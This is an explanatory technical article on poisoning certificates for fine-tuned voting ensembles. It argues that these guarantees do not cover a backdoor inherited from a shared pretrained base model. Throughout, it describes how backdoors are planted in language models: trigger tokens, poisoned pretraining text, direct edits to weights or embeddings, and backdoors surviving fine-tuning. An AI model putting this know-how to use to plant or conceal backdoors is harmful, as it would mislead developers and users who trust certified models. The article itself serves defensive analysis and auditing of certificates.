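# What poisoning certificates for fine-tuned ensembles guarantee when every member shares one pretrained model

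## Background: voting ensembles, poisoned data and the model they share

A voting ensemble is a group of machine-learning models that answer the same question separately. The ensemble outputs the answer that gets the most votes. Engineers have long built ensembles because a group tends to be more accurate than its members. Since about 2020, researchers have also used them as a provable defence against data poisoning, an attack in which somebody adds harmful examples to the data a model learns from. If each member learns from a separate part of the data, a few bad examples can corrupt only a few members, and a large enough majority outvotes them. The vote counts on a given input provide a proof, called the vote certificate, that no attacker who changed up to a certain number of training examples could have altered the answer.

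The members of a language-model ensemble usually start as copies of one large model trained by another organisation. Each copy then gets a little further training on its own separate part of the data, but any fault in the original model is copied into every member.

### Pretraining and fine-tuning

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, a developer trains it to predict the next token across a huge collection of text, called the pretraining corpus. Meta pretrained its Llama 3 models on up to 15 trillion tokens, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). The resulting model can write fluently but hasn't yet been adapted to a particular job. Fine-tuning adapts it by training it further on a much smaller set of examples, such as customer questions with good answers. Both stages adjust the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers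 that determine its output.

An ensemble's base model is the pretrained model its builder starts from. Its publisher may already have tuned it to follow instructions, although many developers use "base model" only for a model that has had no training beyond pretraining. Papers on certificates also use "base classifier" or even "base model" for the ensemble's individual members, but "voter" is a clearer word for them.

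### Poisoned data, backdoors and altered weights

An attacker who poisons a training set by flipping enough labels makes the model worse at everything, and its owner will probably notice. A backdoor is harder to spot because the planted behaviour appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) also distinguishes attacks that degrade overall performance from attacks that leave accuracy on clean inputs intact.

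In *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2025) give a simple example of a trigger, the meaningless token "cf" placed before the film review "This movie is great". A classifier with a matching backdoor might rate every review containing "cf" as negative and classify all other reviews correctly. The survey's other examples of triggers include an added sentence, a change of punctuation, and an exam question written in mock-Elizabethan English. Researchers measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. An ordinary accuracy test contains no triggers, so it can miss even a backdoor with a 100% attack success rate.

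An attacker can plant a backdoor through the fine-tuning data or, earlier, through the base model. The attacker can compromise the base model in two quite different ways.

One attack is to poison the pretraining corpus. The attacker puts text where an honest developer is likely to collect it, and the developer unknowingly trains on it and publishes a model with a backdoor. The attacker never modifies the model directly and has to guess how training on the planted text will change it.

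The other is to alter the weights of a finished model and upload the result for others to download. Zhou and colleagues describe several techniques. The attacker can continue training on poisoned examples or edit selected parameters directly. One method changes only the trigger word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word in the model. Altering the weights gives the attacker much more control, because they can test the backdoor before release and try again if it fails.

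Poisoned pretraining data and edited weights call for different checks on a base model. An audit of the pretraining corpus might find planted text, but it cannot reveal later edits to the weights. Comparing a downloaded file with the publisher's original would reveal tampering in transit, but not poison that the publisher had trained on. The two attacks look alike to the builder of an ensemble because both arrive in a file of weights. Zhou and colleagues list downloaded models and datasets among the commonly exploited routes of attack.

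*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) reports that further training on clean data removes some of these backdoors but leaves others working, an outcome called survival.

### Deep Partition Aggregation

The standard construction for a certified voting ensemble comes from Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*. They designed it for image classifiers and trained each one from scratch. The procedure is short:

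1. Choose a number of voters, $k$. Apply a hash function to every training example, that is, a fixed rule that turns the example into a whole number. Divide the number by $k$, and the remainder determines which of $k$ disjoint parts, or shards, the example goes into. For images, Levine and Feizi simply added up the pixel values.
2. Sort the examples within each shard and fix the random seed for training, so that the same shard always produces the same model.
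3. Train one model on each shard, without letting it see any of the others.
4. Run each new input through all $k$ voters, count their answers and return the most common one. A fixed rule settles ties.

The hash does more than divide up the work. Imagine a builder who dealt the examples out like cards instead, the first to shard one, the second to shard two and so on. An attacker could insert a single example at the top of the list, every later example would move along by one, and the contents of every shard could change. Under the hash rule an example's shard depends on nothing but the example itself, so all the others stay where they were. Adding or deleting one example therefore changes one shard, and through it at most one voter. (Editing an example amounts to deleting the old version and adding a new one. The two versions may hash to different shards, which is why Levine and Feizi count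 an edit as two changes.)

This argument holds whatever the poison does. Even an attacker who gains complete control of the affected voter, and can choose its answer, controls only that voter's vote. The certificate is proved by counting how many votes an attacker would need.

Adding voters gives an attacker more votes to change, but it also leaves each voter a smaller shard to train on, and models trained on very little data are inaccurate. Levine and Feizi measured this effect on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes with 50,000 training images. With 50 shards of about a thousand images, the average voter was right on 56% of test images and the ensemble on 70%. With 1,000 shards of about fifty images, those figures fell to 23% and 45%. Small shards did much less harm on handwritten digits, where 1,200 voters, again with about fifty images each, averaged 77% accuracy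 and the ensemble reached 96%.

Levine and Feizi found a way around the shortage of training data for a narrower kind of attack, in which the attacker can change labels but not images. They trained a shared set of visual features once, on all the images without their labels, and then trained each voter on top of those features with the labels from its own shard. The average accuracy of the 1,000 CIFAR-10 voters rose from 23% to 76%, and that of the ensemble from 45% to 89%. Sharing a component can therefore make an ensemble much more accurate when each voter has little data. It was safe in this case because the attacker, by assumption, could not change the images, which were the only data used to train the shared features.

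### Why language-model ensembles start from one base model

Language models in such ensembles depend on pretraining even more than image classifiers do. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, built an ensemble that chooses which of 150 software tools fits a user's request. They split 50,000 examples into 500 shards of 100 and fine-tuned OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, a small open model, separately on each shard. The model chose correctly 40% of the time without fine-tuning, and fine-tuning raised this to 67%.

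A hundred examples were enough to improve the model's choice of tools. Even at a generous thousand tokens per example, a shard of that many examples would hold 100,000 tokens, and the largest Llama 3 corpus is 150 million times that size. The model's ability to understand English must therefore come from outside the shard.

In principle, each voter could be pretrained separately, but 500 voters would then need 500 pretraining runs. If all the runs used the same corpus, one poisoned document could still reach every voter, so the protection would not cover the pretraining data. Extending Deep Partition Aggregation to pretraining would therefore require splitting the corpus as well. Dividing fifteen trillion tokens among 500 voters would leave 30 billion each, which would produce weaker models. By contrast, Ghitu and Wicker report that training and deploying 500 voters from one shared base model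 took less than two hours on a single graphics processor.

Much of that saving comes from LoRA (low-rank adaptation). Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze each pretrained weight matrix $W_0$ and train only a small update $BA$, the product of two thin matrices, so the layer computes $W_0x + BAx$ for an input $x$. They estimate that storing 100 adapted versions of the 350-gigabyte GPT-3 takes about 354 gigabytes instead of 35 terabytes. Because $B$ starts at zero, every voter is an exact copy of the base model before its first training step.

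A LoRA ensemble of 500 voters is thus, quite literally, one stored model and 500 small corrections to it.

Developers also build on a narrower range of base models than the number of published models would suggest. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) found that Alibaba's Qwen family accounted for 69% of new fine-tunes and adaptations on the model-sharing site Hugging Face by February 2026, with Meta's Llama at 11%. Large companies use the same models. Airbnb told US congressional investigators that it runs customised versions of Qwen models, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

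### Common-mode failure

A common-mode failure is the failure of several supposedly redundant parts, in the same way, from a single cause, such as a fault in a component they share. This is close to the definition in Electropedia's *common mode failure* (2014), an entry in the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission. A later general entry, Electropedia's *common mode failures* (2024), requires only that the parts fail in the same way and allows for different causes. Reliability engineers often say "common-cause failure" to stress the single cause.

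The first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, in June 1996, failed because a backup unit had the same software fault as the unit it was meant to replace. The rocket carried two inertial reference systems, which measure its attitude and movement. One was active, and the other ran alongside it as a backup. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the two had identical hardware and software, carried over almost unchanged from Ariane 4. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed faster than Ariane 4, and a number related to that speed became too large for the software to convert to a 16-bit format. The specification required a unit to shut down its processor after any such error. The backup shut down first. The active unit had the same error in the next 72-millisecond data cycle, which left the flight computer with no working unit to switch to. The rocket veered off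 course and broke up about 40 seconds after the start of the flight sequence.

The backup would have helped if a gyroscope had broken, since two gyroscopes seldom break in the same second, but it gave no protection against a mistake in software that both units ran. The Inquiry Board traced the design to the Ariane programme's habit of planning only for random hardware failures, and objected to the underlying view that software is correct until someone shows it is at fault.

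A fine-tuned ensemble has a similar layout. A developer trains the base model on the pretraining corpus, and the builder of the ensemble makes $k$ copies of that model. The hash divides the fine-tuning data into $k$ shards, and the builder fine-tunes each copy on a different shard to produce one voter. The ensemble combines the outputs of all $k$ voters in a single vote.

A poisoned fine-tuning example enters only one shard, so it can change at most one of the 500 votes. A backdoor in the base model, whether from a poisoned pretraining document or an edit to the weights, is present in all 500 copies before the hash assigns any examples to shards. Fine-tuning may remove it from some copies, but sharding does not block it, and the vote certificate counts only changes to the fine-tuning data.

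## Working out what the certificate still proves

The proof of a vote certificate is a short counting argument. In Levine and Feizi's version, a voter's answer depends only on its training data and the input, because they trained every voter from scratch. A fine-tuned voter's answer also depends on its base model, so the proof needs a third variable.

Let $\theta$ stand for the base model, $D$ for the fine-tuning data and $x$ for an input. The hash splits $D$ into shards $D_1,\dots,D_k$, and voter $i$ is the base model fine-tuned on $D_i$. Its answer is $f(x;\theta,D_i)$. The ensemble's answer is the one with the most votes:

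$$F(x;\theta,D)=\arg\max_c\, n_c,\qquad n_c=\text{the number of voters } i \text{ with } f(x;\theta,D_i)=c.$$

### Counting the votes

Suppose an attacker makes $r$ changes to $D$, where each change inserts or deletes one example. Call the result $D'$.

1. Each change alters one shard, so at most $r$ shards of $D'$ differ from those of $D$.
2. A voter whose shard stayed the same has the same base model, the same data and the same random seed as before, so it gives the same answer. At most $r$ voters answer differently.
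3. Let $a$ be the leading answer and $b$ any other. A voter does the most damage by switching from $a$ to $b$. That costs $a$ one vote and gives $b$ one, so the gap between them shrinks by two.
4. After $r$ changes, $a$ therefore still leads $b$ by at least $n_a-n_b-2r$ votes.

If $a$ led its closest rival by at least $2r+1$ votes to begin with, it still leads by at least one, and the ensemble's answer is the same as before. Taking $b$ to be the runner-up and rounding down gives the certified radius:

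$$r(x;\theta,D)=\left\lfloor\frac{n_a-n_b-1}{2}\right\rfloor.$$

Papers report this number differently. Levine and Feizi account for the tie-breaking rule. If ties go to $a$, a gap of $2r$ is enough, which can add one to the radius. Ghitu and Wicker use the condition with $2r+1$, but they define their "stability radius" as the smallest number of changes that succeeds, so their radius of 25 is 24 here.

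An edit counts as two changes because it may touch two shards, so a radius of 24 covers any mix of insertions and deletions totalling 24, but only 12 edits. A builder can avoid counting an edit twice by assigning shards according to something the attacker cannot alter. For attacks that change only labels, Levine and Feizi assign shards without using the labels, so a relabelled example stays in its shard. In *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, Rose and Oprea (2026) count replacements and exclude insertions and deletions, so a certificate against 24 changes covers different attacks under their definition than under Levine and Feizi's.

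### The same base model on both sides

The base model matters only in step 2. That step needs the two ensembles, one trained on $D$ and one on $D'$, to start from the same $\theta$. It does not need $\theta$ to be any good. So for every base model $\theta$, clean or poisoned,

$$F(x;\theta,D')=F(x;\theta,D)\quad\text{whenever } D' \text{ is within } r(x;\theta,D) \text{ changes of } D.$$

This guarantee is conditional on the base model. It holds for whichever one the builder used, but it does not establish that the model is sound or protect against a bad one. The theorem compares two datasets under one base model, not a tampered base model $\theta'$ with the untampered $\theta$, so $F(x;\theta',D)$ and $F(x;\theta,D)$ can differ on every input without contradicting it.

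The same point follows from Rose and Oprea's more general definition. They call a predictor robust at a given training set and test input if its answer stays the same under every change in a declared set. The set covers changes to the training data and the test input, but not to a pretrained model. It limits how many training examples the attacker may replace, how far each example's features may move, how far its label may move, and how far the test input may move.

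For a vote certificate, the fourth limit is zero because the test input $x$ is the same on both sides. The certificate therefore doesn't compare an input with its triggered version either. A certificate that allows the test input to change would give some protection against a poisoned base model, because the calculation uses the model as it is, including any backdoor. But it would cover only triggers up to the declared size, and Rose and Oprea's framework is for numerical inputs, such as images.

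The counting argument extends to an attacker who can change the base model, but it cannot certify any prediction against that attacker. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, let each training example reach several voters. If one change can reach $m$ voters, it can shrink the gap by $2m$, so guaranteeing that a prediction survives $r$ changes requires a gap of at least $2rm+1$. A fine-tuning example in an ordinary partition reaches one voter, so $m=1$. The base model reaches all $k$ voters, so $m=k$. Certifying against even one change to it would require a gap of $2k+1$ votes, but an ensemble of $k$ voters cannot produce a gap larger than $k$.

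The certified radius is zero, even for a unanimous vote, because one change to the shared base model can affect every member. Wang and colleagues get a better bound by checking how the affected voters vote, but this cannot help when the change affects all of them. A radius of zero means that counting votes cannot rule out a successful attack, not that every tampered base model would succeed.

A builder can also break step 2 by accident, by giving all the voters something computed from the full dataset. Levine and Feizi found a small leak of this kind in the image-classification code they started from, which normalised each voter's images with constants calculated over the entire training set. In principle, one poisoned image could have influenced every voter, so they recalculated the constants separately for each subset. Choosing the base model can cause the same problem. If a builder tests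 five base models on all the fine-tuning data and keeps the most accurate, $\theta$ depends on $D$, and a few poisoned examples might change which model is chosen. For the theorem to apply, the builder has to choose the base model before looking at $D$, or choose it using separate data that the attacker cannot tamper with.

### An example with 60 voters

Suppose an ensemble of 60 voters labels film reviews positive, negative or mixed. Its base model has a backdoor that tends to make it answer "negative" when a review contains the token "cf".

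On the clean review "This movie is great", 55 voters predict "positive" and 5 predict "mixed". The gap is 50 and the radius is 24. After the worst possible 24 changes, "positive" would still win 31 to 29, but a 25th could produce a tie.

Now somebody puts "cf" in front of the review. The backdoor has survived fine-tuning in most voters, so 57 answer "negative" and 3 answer "positive". The gap is 54 and the radius is 26. The ensemble's answer is wrong, but its certificate is stronger than the one for the right answer on the clean review.

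Both certificates are correct, but the second also limits the builder, because a corrective example is itself a change to the fine-tuning data. By the same theorem, no set of 26 corrective examples, however well chosen, can remove the attacker's answer on this input. At 27 the proof no longer applies, but success is still far from certain, because each example would have to land in a different shard and flip that shard's voter by itself. The builder may use many more than 26 examples and put some in every shard, but writing useful ones requires knowing the trigger. Replacing the base model would affect all 60 voters at once.

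The larger radius is to be expected, because a surviving backdoor gives all the voters the same strong reason to agree, whereas voters with different shards disagree when a clean input is hard. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022), which studies how much poison any defence can tolerate, has to exclude the extreme case of learning methods that give the same answer whatever the training data contain, such as one that always predicts class 0. Nobody can poison such a method, because it learns nothing. On a triggered input, a voter with a surviving backdoor comes close to this, since its shard hardly affects its answer. If all 60 voters behaved that way, the radius would be 29, the highest that 60 votes can give under this formula.

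A sound base model also raises the certified radius by making the ensemble members agree. In *Pre-trained Encoders in Self-Supervised Learning Improve Secure and Privacy-preserving Supervised Learning*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2022) raised the average certified number of poisoned examples from 2.8 to 68.8 on one image dataset by adding a shared pretrained model that they assumed to be clean. A large radius can therefore come from either a good base model or a well-planted backdoor.

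The same problem had already appeared in certificates against small changes to an input image. In *Breaking certified defenses*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) altered a photograph so that a certified classifier mislabelled it and gave the wrong label a radius of 0.24, compared with 0.13 for the original photograph. The alteration was larger than the certificate covered, so they called the certificate "technically correct". On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, altered images had larger average radii than natural ones at all four noise settings tested. On the larger ImageNet photographs, this held at only one of three settings. An unusually large radius is therefore not a reliable sign of an attack, nor does it show that the label is correct. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) states more generally that such certificates "cannot intrinsically distinguish between clean or adversarial examples".

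### Independence was never an assumption

The certificate does not require the voters to be independent, though some other arguments for voting do. If each of 60 voters had a 5% chance of error and the errors were independent, the chance of 31 or more being wrong together would be about 1 in $10^{24}$. That calculation does not hold when the voters share a backdoor, because their errors are no longer independent.

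The vote certificate contains no such calculation. None of its four steps uses a probability, and step 3 assumes that every affected voter does the worst thing possible. The certificate needs a limit on how many voters one change can affect, and voters can satisfy that even if they are near-copies of each other.

Levine and Feizi built an ensemble that shows this, for the task of telling handwritten 1s from 7s. They first sorted the images into two clusters without using any labels, then gave each of 13,007 voters the label of a different training image. Each voter gives its image's label to every new image in the same cluster and the opposite label to the rest. All the voters therefore use the same rule, except that some have the two labels swapped. Although the voters are far from independent, the ensemble was right on 95.5% of test images, and each of those answers had a valid certificate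 against 5,952 changed labels, almost 46% of the training set.

The clusters affect every ensemble member's vote, as a shared base model does. They are safe here because the attacker can change only labels, which is also why Levine and Feizi's shared visual features are safe. The certificate doesn't cover an attacker who could move the clusters, or a backdoored base model. If the base model is backdoored, the proof remains sound, but it covers only changes to the fine-tuning data.

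The two diagnoses suggest different repairs. To get a guarantee that covers the base model, a builder has to limit how many voters one base model can reach, or establish something about the base model itself. A builder who blamed dependence between voters might instead try different random seeds or more varied shards. Those measures might change how many voters keep the backdoor, but they leave the proof unchanged.

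### What a builder can still use

The conditional guarantee is useful whenever the people who can tamper with the fine-tuning data did not publish the base model, as is the case with customer feedback, contractors' labels and scraped web pages. The certificate then holds in full on every input where it gives a radius, even if the attacker knows the base model perfectly.

The certificate even covers an attacker who knows of a dormant backdoor in the base model and adds fine-tuning examples to activate it. Even if a single example is enough to activate the backdoor, it does so in only one voter. Adding 24 such examples would therefore not be enough to change the ensemble's prediction on the clean review above.

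A certificate can also help the builder investigate a wrong answer. Suppose the ensemble wrongly calls the "cf" review negative, with a radius of 26, and the builder suspects that 20 poisoned examples slipped into the fine-tuning data. Deleting them would make 20 changes to the dataset, which is within the radius, so the theorem guarantees that the ensemble would have made the same mistake without them. In general, $r$ or fewer added examples can't have caused a wrong answer certified at radius $r$, and the builder can establish this without retraining. If the builder instead suspects edits to existing examples, the limit here is 13 edits.

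This argument works even if the present dataset is poisoned, and Ghitu and Wicker stress that the method does not assume clean training data. The radius comes from the current ensemble's votes, and if poisoning the clean dataset took 20 changes, reversing them also takes 20.

Investigators sometimes start from a prediction and look for the training examples responsible for it. *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed* (2023) gives algorithms that search for a minimal set of training examples whose removal would flip the prediction. A vote certificate puts a lower limit on the size of any such set. For the "cf" review, a search for a set of 26 or fewer examples cannot succeed.

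Ruling out small groups of fine-tuning examples doesn't prove that the base model is at fault. An attacker might have poisoned 60 examples, one in each shard. An honest mistake might affect the whole dataset, or the fine-tuning procedure might be the cause. But when the radius is larger than any plausible number of poisoned examples, the builder can stop searching the fine-tuning data for a few bad ones and examine what all the voters share.

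### Stability and validity

The certificate described so far guarantees that poisoning will not change an answer. Ghitu and Wicker call this property stability. They distinguish it from validity, which means that an attacker cannot make the ensemble produce a particular harmful answer chosen in advance. In their example, a chatbot gives advice on cleaning a kitchen surface. Poisoning that changes the opening from "You should" to "To sanitize" violates stability but harms nobody, while poisoning that makes the chatbot recommend mixing bleach with ammonia violates validity.

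Validity requires a separate vote count. Ghitu and Wicker's algorithm, Targeted Partition Aggregation, calculates the fewest votes that must move to make the named answer win. It repeatedly takes a vote from whichever answer is ahead and gives it to the named one. On the clean film review, "negative" starts with no votes. After 27 votes have moved, "positive" still leads by 28 to 27, and the 28th puts "negative" in front. So 27 changes cannot produce "negative", although 25 might be enough to produce "mixed".

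For longer text, Ghitu and Wicker repeat the count for each token of the harmful sentence. They give every voter the prompt and the words before that token, then calculate how many changes would make that token win. They use the smallest count as the figure for the whole sentence. This is cautious because an attacker who wants the complete sentence has to win at every token.

The table shows both counts for the film-review ensemble. Its last row adds a case where fine-tuning removed the backdoor from most of the voters.

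| Input | Votes | Changes that cannot alter the answer (stability) | Changes that cannot produce "negative" (validity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean review | 55 positive, 5 mixed | 24 | 27 |
| Review with "cf", backdoor active in 57 voters | 57 negative, 3 positive | 26 | None: "negative" has already won |
| Review with "cf", backdoor active in 20 voters | 40 positive, 20 negative | 9 | 9 |

As long as the trigger is unknown, the builder's tests contain only inputs like the one in the first row. Both certificates are true for that input, but they apply only to it. Large radii on a thousand clean reviews therefore guarantee nothing about the same reviews with "cf" in front. A validity certificate concerns the answer the attacker wants, but it proves only that someone who changes up to 27 fine-tuning examples cannot produce that answer on the clean review. Ghitu and Wicker list triggered backdoors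 among the threats their method does not cover.

When a triggered input arrives in use, the stability certificate in the second row is 26, which looks reassuring, while the validity certificate visibly fails because the output is already the named answer. That failure is useful as an alarm only if the operator could name the harmful answer beforehand. An operator can't ban "negative" from a review classifier, since it is the right answer for many reviews, but can list advice to mix bleach with ammonia, which is wrong in reply to any prompt. An ordinary output filter would catch that advice just as well, and both methods would miss a harmful answer that nobody had listed.

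In the third row, the majority vote is still correct despite the backdoor. The backdoor changed 20 votes before anyone touched the fine-tuning data. The radius of 9 correctly accounts for those lost votes and gives the number of further changes the ensemble can survive on this input. The operator sees only a low radius, which might equally come from a difficult review, and cannot infer that another trigger would also change only 20 votes.

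A guarantee against an unknown trigger has to hold for every possible input. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, offer one of this kind for a single language model that should keep to one subject. They add a second, smaller model, the guide, which they train only on text about that subject. The main model proposes a reply $y$ to the prompt $x$. The system accepts the reply if the main model's probability for it is at most $2^{cN}$ times the guide's probability $G(y)$, where $N$ is the length of the reply and $c$ is a setting. Otherwise it tries again, up to $T$ times, and then declines to answer. For every prompt, the probability of returning $y$ is therefore at most

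$$2^{cN}\cdot T\cdot G(y).$$

The bound does not depend on the prompt, because the guide never receives it. It therefore covers prompts that contain an undiscovered trigger. Emde and colleagues illustrate what level might be useful with a service that handles ten requests a second and can tolerate a particular kind of forbidden reply about once a year. Such a service would need a bound of roughly one in a billion.

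The method only helps when the attacker's output looks unlike normal replies. "Negative" is an everyday answer for a review classifier, so a guide trained on such answers would give it a high probability and the bound would be useless. The method also requires trusting the guide instead of the main model. An operator can calculate $G(y)$ for any forbidden reply they think of, but must rely on the guide to give the others a low probability. In one experiment, Emde and colleagues trained a guide of 33.7 million parameters from scratch on Shakespeare's plays, while the main model was a fine-tuned version of Google's Gemma 2. That guide had no pretrained weights from which to inherit a backdoor, but a guide fine-tuned from the same base model as the voters could inherit one.

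## Checking what published certificates take on trust

A paper that certifies a fine-tuned model against poisoning usually proves its theorem for one fixed base model, and the abstract seldom mentions this. A reader can find the condition in the threat model (the part that sets out what the attacker knows and can do), in the theorem's notation and in the experimental set-up. Four checks are usually enough:

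1. Find out what the attacker may change. Note which dataset the budget applies to, whether one unit of it buys an inserted example, an edited one or a changed label, and whether the test input stays fixed.
2. List everything that all the voters share. Pretrained weights belong on the list, and so does a feature extractor, a constant computed from the full dataset, or a tool that cleans the data before training. The certificate doesn't cover any shared part that the attacker is not allowed to change.
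3. See whether the authors declare each shared part clean or leave it out without comment. The gap in the proof is the same, but a declared assumption at least tells the builder what to verify.
4. Look for an experiment in which the attack came in through a shared part.

Some certificates compare a model trained on clean data with one trained on poisoned data, without any voting. For these, the second check is to identify what the two models have in common.

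### Ghitu and Wicker's certificates

Ghitu and Wicker let the attacker insert and delete examples of any kind, up to a budget, in the dataset used for what they call "(post-)training". The attacker also knows the architecture, the data, the training order and the hyperparameters. In each experiment, all the voters start from one pretrained model. They don't say that this model is clean, but their definition of the attacker leaves out poisoned pretraining data and backdoors written into weights, both of which they mention in their survey of earlier work. They are most explicit in the section on preference training, where they call the certificates "specific to manipulations of preference datasets". Their remark that the method doesn't assume clean training data refers only to the fine-tuning data.

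Their largest experiment is the tool-calling ensemble of 500 voters, in which fine-tuning raised the accuracy of OLMo-2-1B-Instruct from 40% to 67%. To certify validity, Ghitu and Wicker treated every other valid tool call as the harmful output and calculated how many changes an attacker would need to produce it. The median was 249 out of a possible 250, or about 0.5% of the 50,000 examples. (The certified radius, as defined above, is one less: 248.)

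Taken at face value, a median of 249 means that at least 497 of the 500 voters chose the same tool on a typical request. But the formula printed for their algorithm, Targeted Partition Aggregation, returns the total number of votes the harmful answer would have when it caught up with its rivals, including any it had at the start. If the harmful answer started with none, that total equals the number of votes that must move, as on the clean film review, where both are 28. On the review with 40 votes for "positive" and 20 for "negative", the formula returns 30, although moving 11 votes is enough to make "negative" win by 31 to 29.

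If 300 voters choose one tool and 200 choose another, the printed formula gives 250 for the second tool, the same as after a unanimous vote, even though 51 changed votes would be enough to make that tool win. If the tool-calling experiment used the formula as printed, its median of 249 is no evidence that the voters nearly all agreed. Anyone who reimplements the method should subtract the votes that the harmful answer already has.

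The preference-training experiment used fewer voters. In preference training, a developer trains a model to favour the better reply in each pair. Ghitu and Wicker split Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless replies into 20 shards and built one ensemble each from OLMo-1B, Gemma2-2B and Qwen1.5-4B. The rule requires a gap of 19 votes to certify a prediction against nine changes, so all 20 voters must agree. The share of prompts certified at nine changes is therefore also the share on which all 20 voters chose the same first token. It was 46% for OLMo, 23% for Qwen and 10% for Gemma. A version with a run-off between the leading candidates raised the certified shares to 62%, 54% and 42%.

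They also certified that an attacker with nine changes could not force the first token of a particular harmful reply. This held for 55% of prompts with OLMo, 39% with Qwen and 26% with Gemma. The figure above 90% in their results summary comes from a collective certificate, which assumes that the attacker must spread one budget of changes over a batch of 100 prompts. An attacker who targets a single prompt can use the whole budget on it, so the lower figures apply.

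Finally, Ghitu and Wicker ran a real attack. They poisoned about 10% of the preference data so that a prompt ending in "What do you think?" would make the model mention a chosen subject, such as Tesla. They then measured the increase in mentions over a model trained on clean data. For a single OLMo-1B model the increase was as high as 48.9%, and the ensemble cut it to 5.7%. The 5.7% increase was the largest for any ensemble in 24 comparisons, and the ensemble did better than the single model in all 24.

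The certificate can't explain this success, because it covers at most nine changes with 20 voters, and poisoning a tenth of the dataset puts poison into practically every shard. Voting may still have helped, but each voter also trained for only 250 steps, compared with 5,000 for the single model, and may have learned less of the backdoor as a result.

All of these attacks poison the fine-tuning data. Ghitu and Wicker never test voters that start from a tampered base model, so the drop from 48.9% to 5.7% doesn't show how well voting would defend against a backdoor that every voter inherits from that model.

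### Other certificates

Gupta and Krishna (2023), in *Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems*, tested the same kind of voting with text classifiers fine-tuned from BERT, an early pretrained language model. With 100 voters on a sentiment dataset, the attack success rate fell from 100% to 17%, and accuracy fell from 95% to 88%. They took their trigger, "cf", from a paper on attacks through pretrained weights, but planted it through the fine-tuning data. In their limitations section, they mention attacks on the weights of models like BERT and warn that "the results might be different on those attacks".

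They also propose a variant that needs less compute, which trains one final classifier on the voters' combined answers for the whole training set. It did slightly better against the attack, at 14%. However, every poisoned example can influence the one model that gives the answer, so the counting argument no longer applies. The second check also catches this kind of problem.

For the version with shared visual features, Levine and Feizi explicitly assume that "the unlabeled data is trustworthy", so a builder who uses that version knows what has to be true of the images.

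TextGuard, a 2023 method by Pei and colleagues, needs the same check. Ghitu and Wicker describe it as a sharding and majority-voting scheme with guarantees against trigger words in text classification. Whether those guarantees cover a backdoor in the base model depends on whether the classifiers share pretrained weights and whether the theorem allows those weights to change.

Several other certificates use no fine-tuned voters but depend on a pretrained model in much the same way. *FCert* (Wang, Zou and Jia, 2024) certifies classifiers that a user builds from a few labelled examples per class, called support samples. A pretrained model turns each sample into a list of numbers, its features. For a new input, FCert measures the distance from the input's features to those of every support sample, drops the largest and smallest distances within each class, and averages the rest. It picks the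 class with the smallest average. A few poisoned samples can change these trimmed averages only by a limited amount, which the certificate calculates.

The attacker in this paper knows all the parameters of the pretrained model but can change only support samples. The notation reflects this restriction. The paper first writes the prediction as a function of the test input, the support set and the pretrained model $g$, then drops $g$ "for simplicity reasons".

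*Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (Lai, Xue and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to models such as CLIP, which were trained on images paired with text. Its method, LeFCert, compares a new image with the text of each class label as well as with the support samples, and gives the label text more weight when the samples agree closely with it. On one image dataset, with three poisoned samples, LeFCert was both correct and certified on 92% of test images, against 70% for FCert. Part of the decision now depends on the text encoder, which an attacker limited to support samples can't alter. This is sensible if the model is sound, but if it has a backdoor, using LeFCert increases the model's influence over the answer while also raising the certified figure.

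Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, certify a single model by tracking, for each weight, an interval that contains every value poisoned data could have produced so far in training. They call the data for both pretraining and fine-tuning potentially untrustworthy in their introduction. But each interval starts as a single point, the initial weight, so the certificate covers only the training that follows. Starting with wider intervals could in principle cover small edits to the base model, but the bounds already loosen as training goes on.

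Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2024), in *Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning*, add random noise to the training images and remove it with an off-the-shelf diffusion model, a type of image generator. They repeat this many times, train a classifier each time and take a vote, which gives a smoothing certificate against small changes to the training images. All the classifiers share the denoiser. Some also start from a pretrained model, which the authors recommend taking from "legitimate repositories". This relies on trusting the supplier rather than testing the model. They also note that their certificate doesn't hold once a trigger alters the test input.

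The table gives each attacker in the authors' own words.

| Certificate | What the attacker does | Shared part that the certificate leaves out | How the authors treat that part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghitu and Wicker | "unbounded, general poisoning attacks of features, labels, or both" | Base model | Leave it out without comment |
| Levine and Feizi, shared features | "changes only the label" | Features learned from unlabelled images | Declare the images trustworthy |
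| FCert | "arbitrarily manipulate the inputs and labels of T support samples" | Pretrained feature extractor | Let the attacker know it but not change it |
| Lai and colleagues | "arbitrarily poison at most T support samples" | Pretrained image (or graph) and text encoders | Let the attacker know them but not change them |
| Sosnin and colleagues | "adding and/or removing up to n data-points" | Initial weights | Mention poisoned pretraining data as a danger, then fix the weights |
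| Hong and colleagues | "injecting a few poisons that visually appear to be correctly-labeled" | Denoiser and any pretrained starting model | Take them off the shelf |

### How much of a large radius comes from the base model

If a builder makes 500 copies of OLMo-2-1B-Instruct without fine-tuning them, and runs them without randomness, all 500 give the same answer to the same request. Every vote is then unanimous, and every radius is as large as it can be. This ensemble is right only 40% of the time, but its median radius is slightly larger than that of the ensemble Ghitu and Wicker trained.

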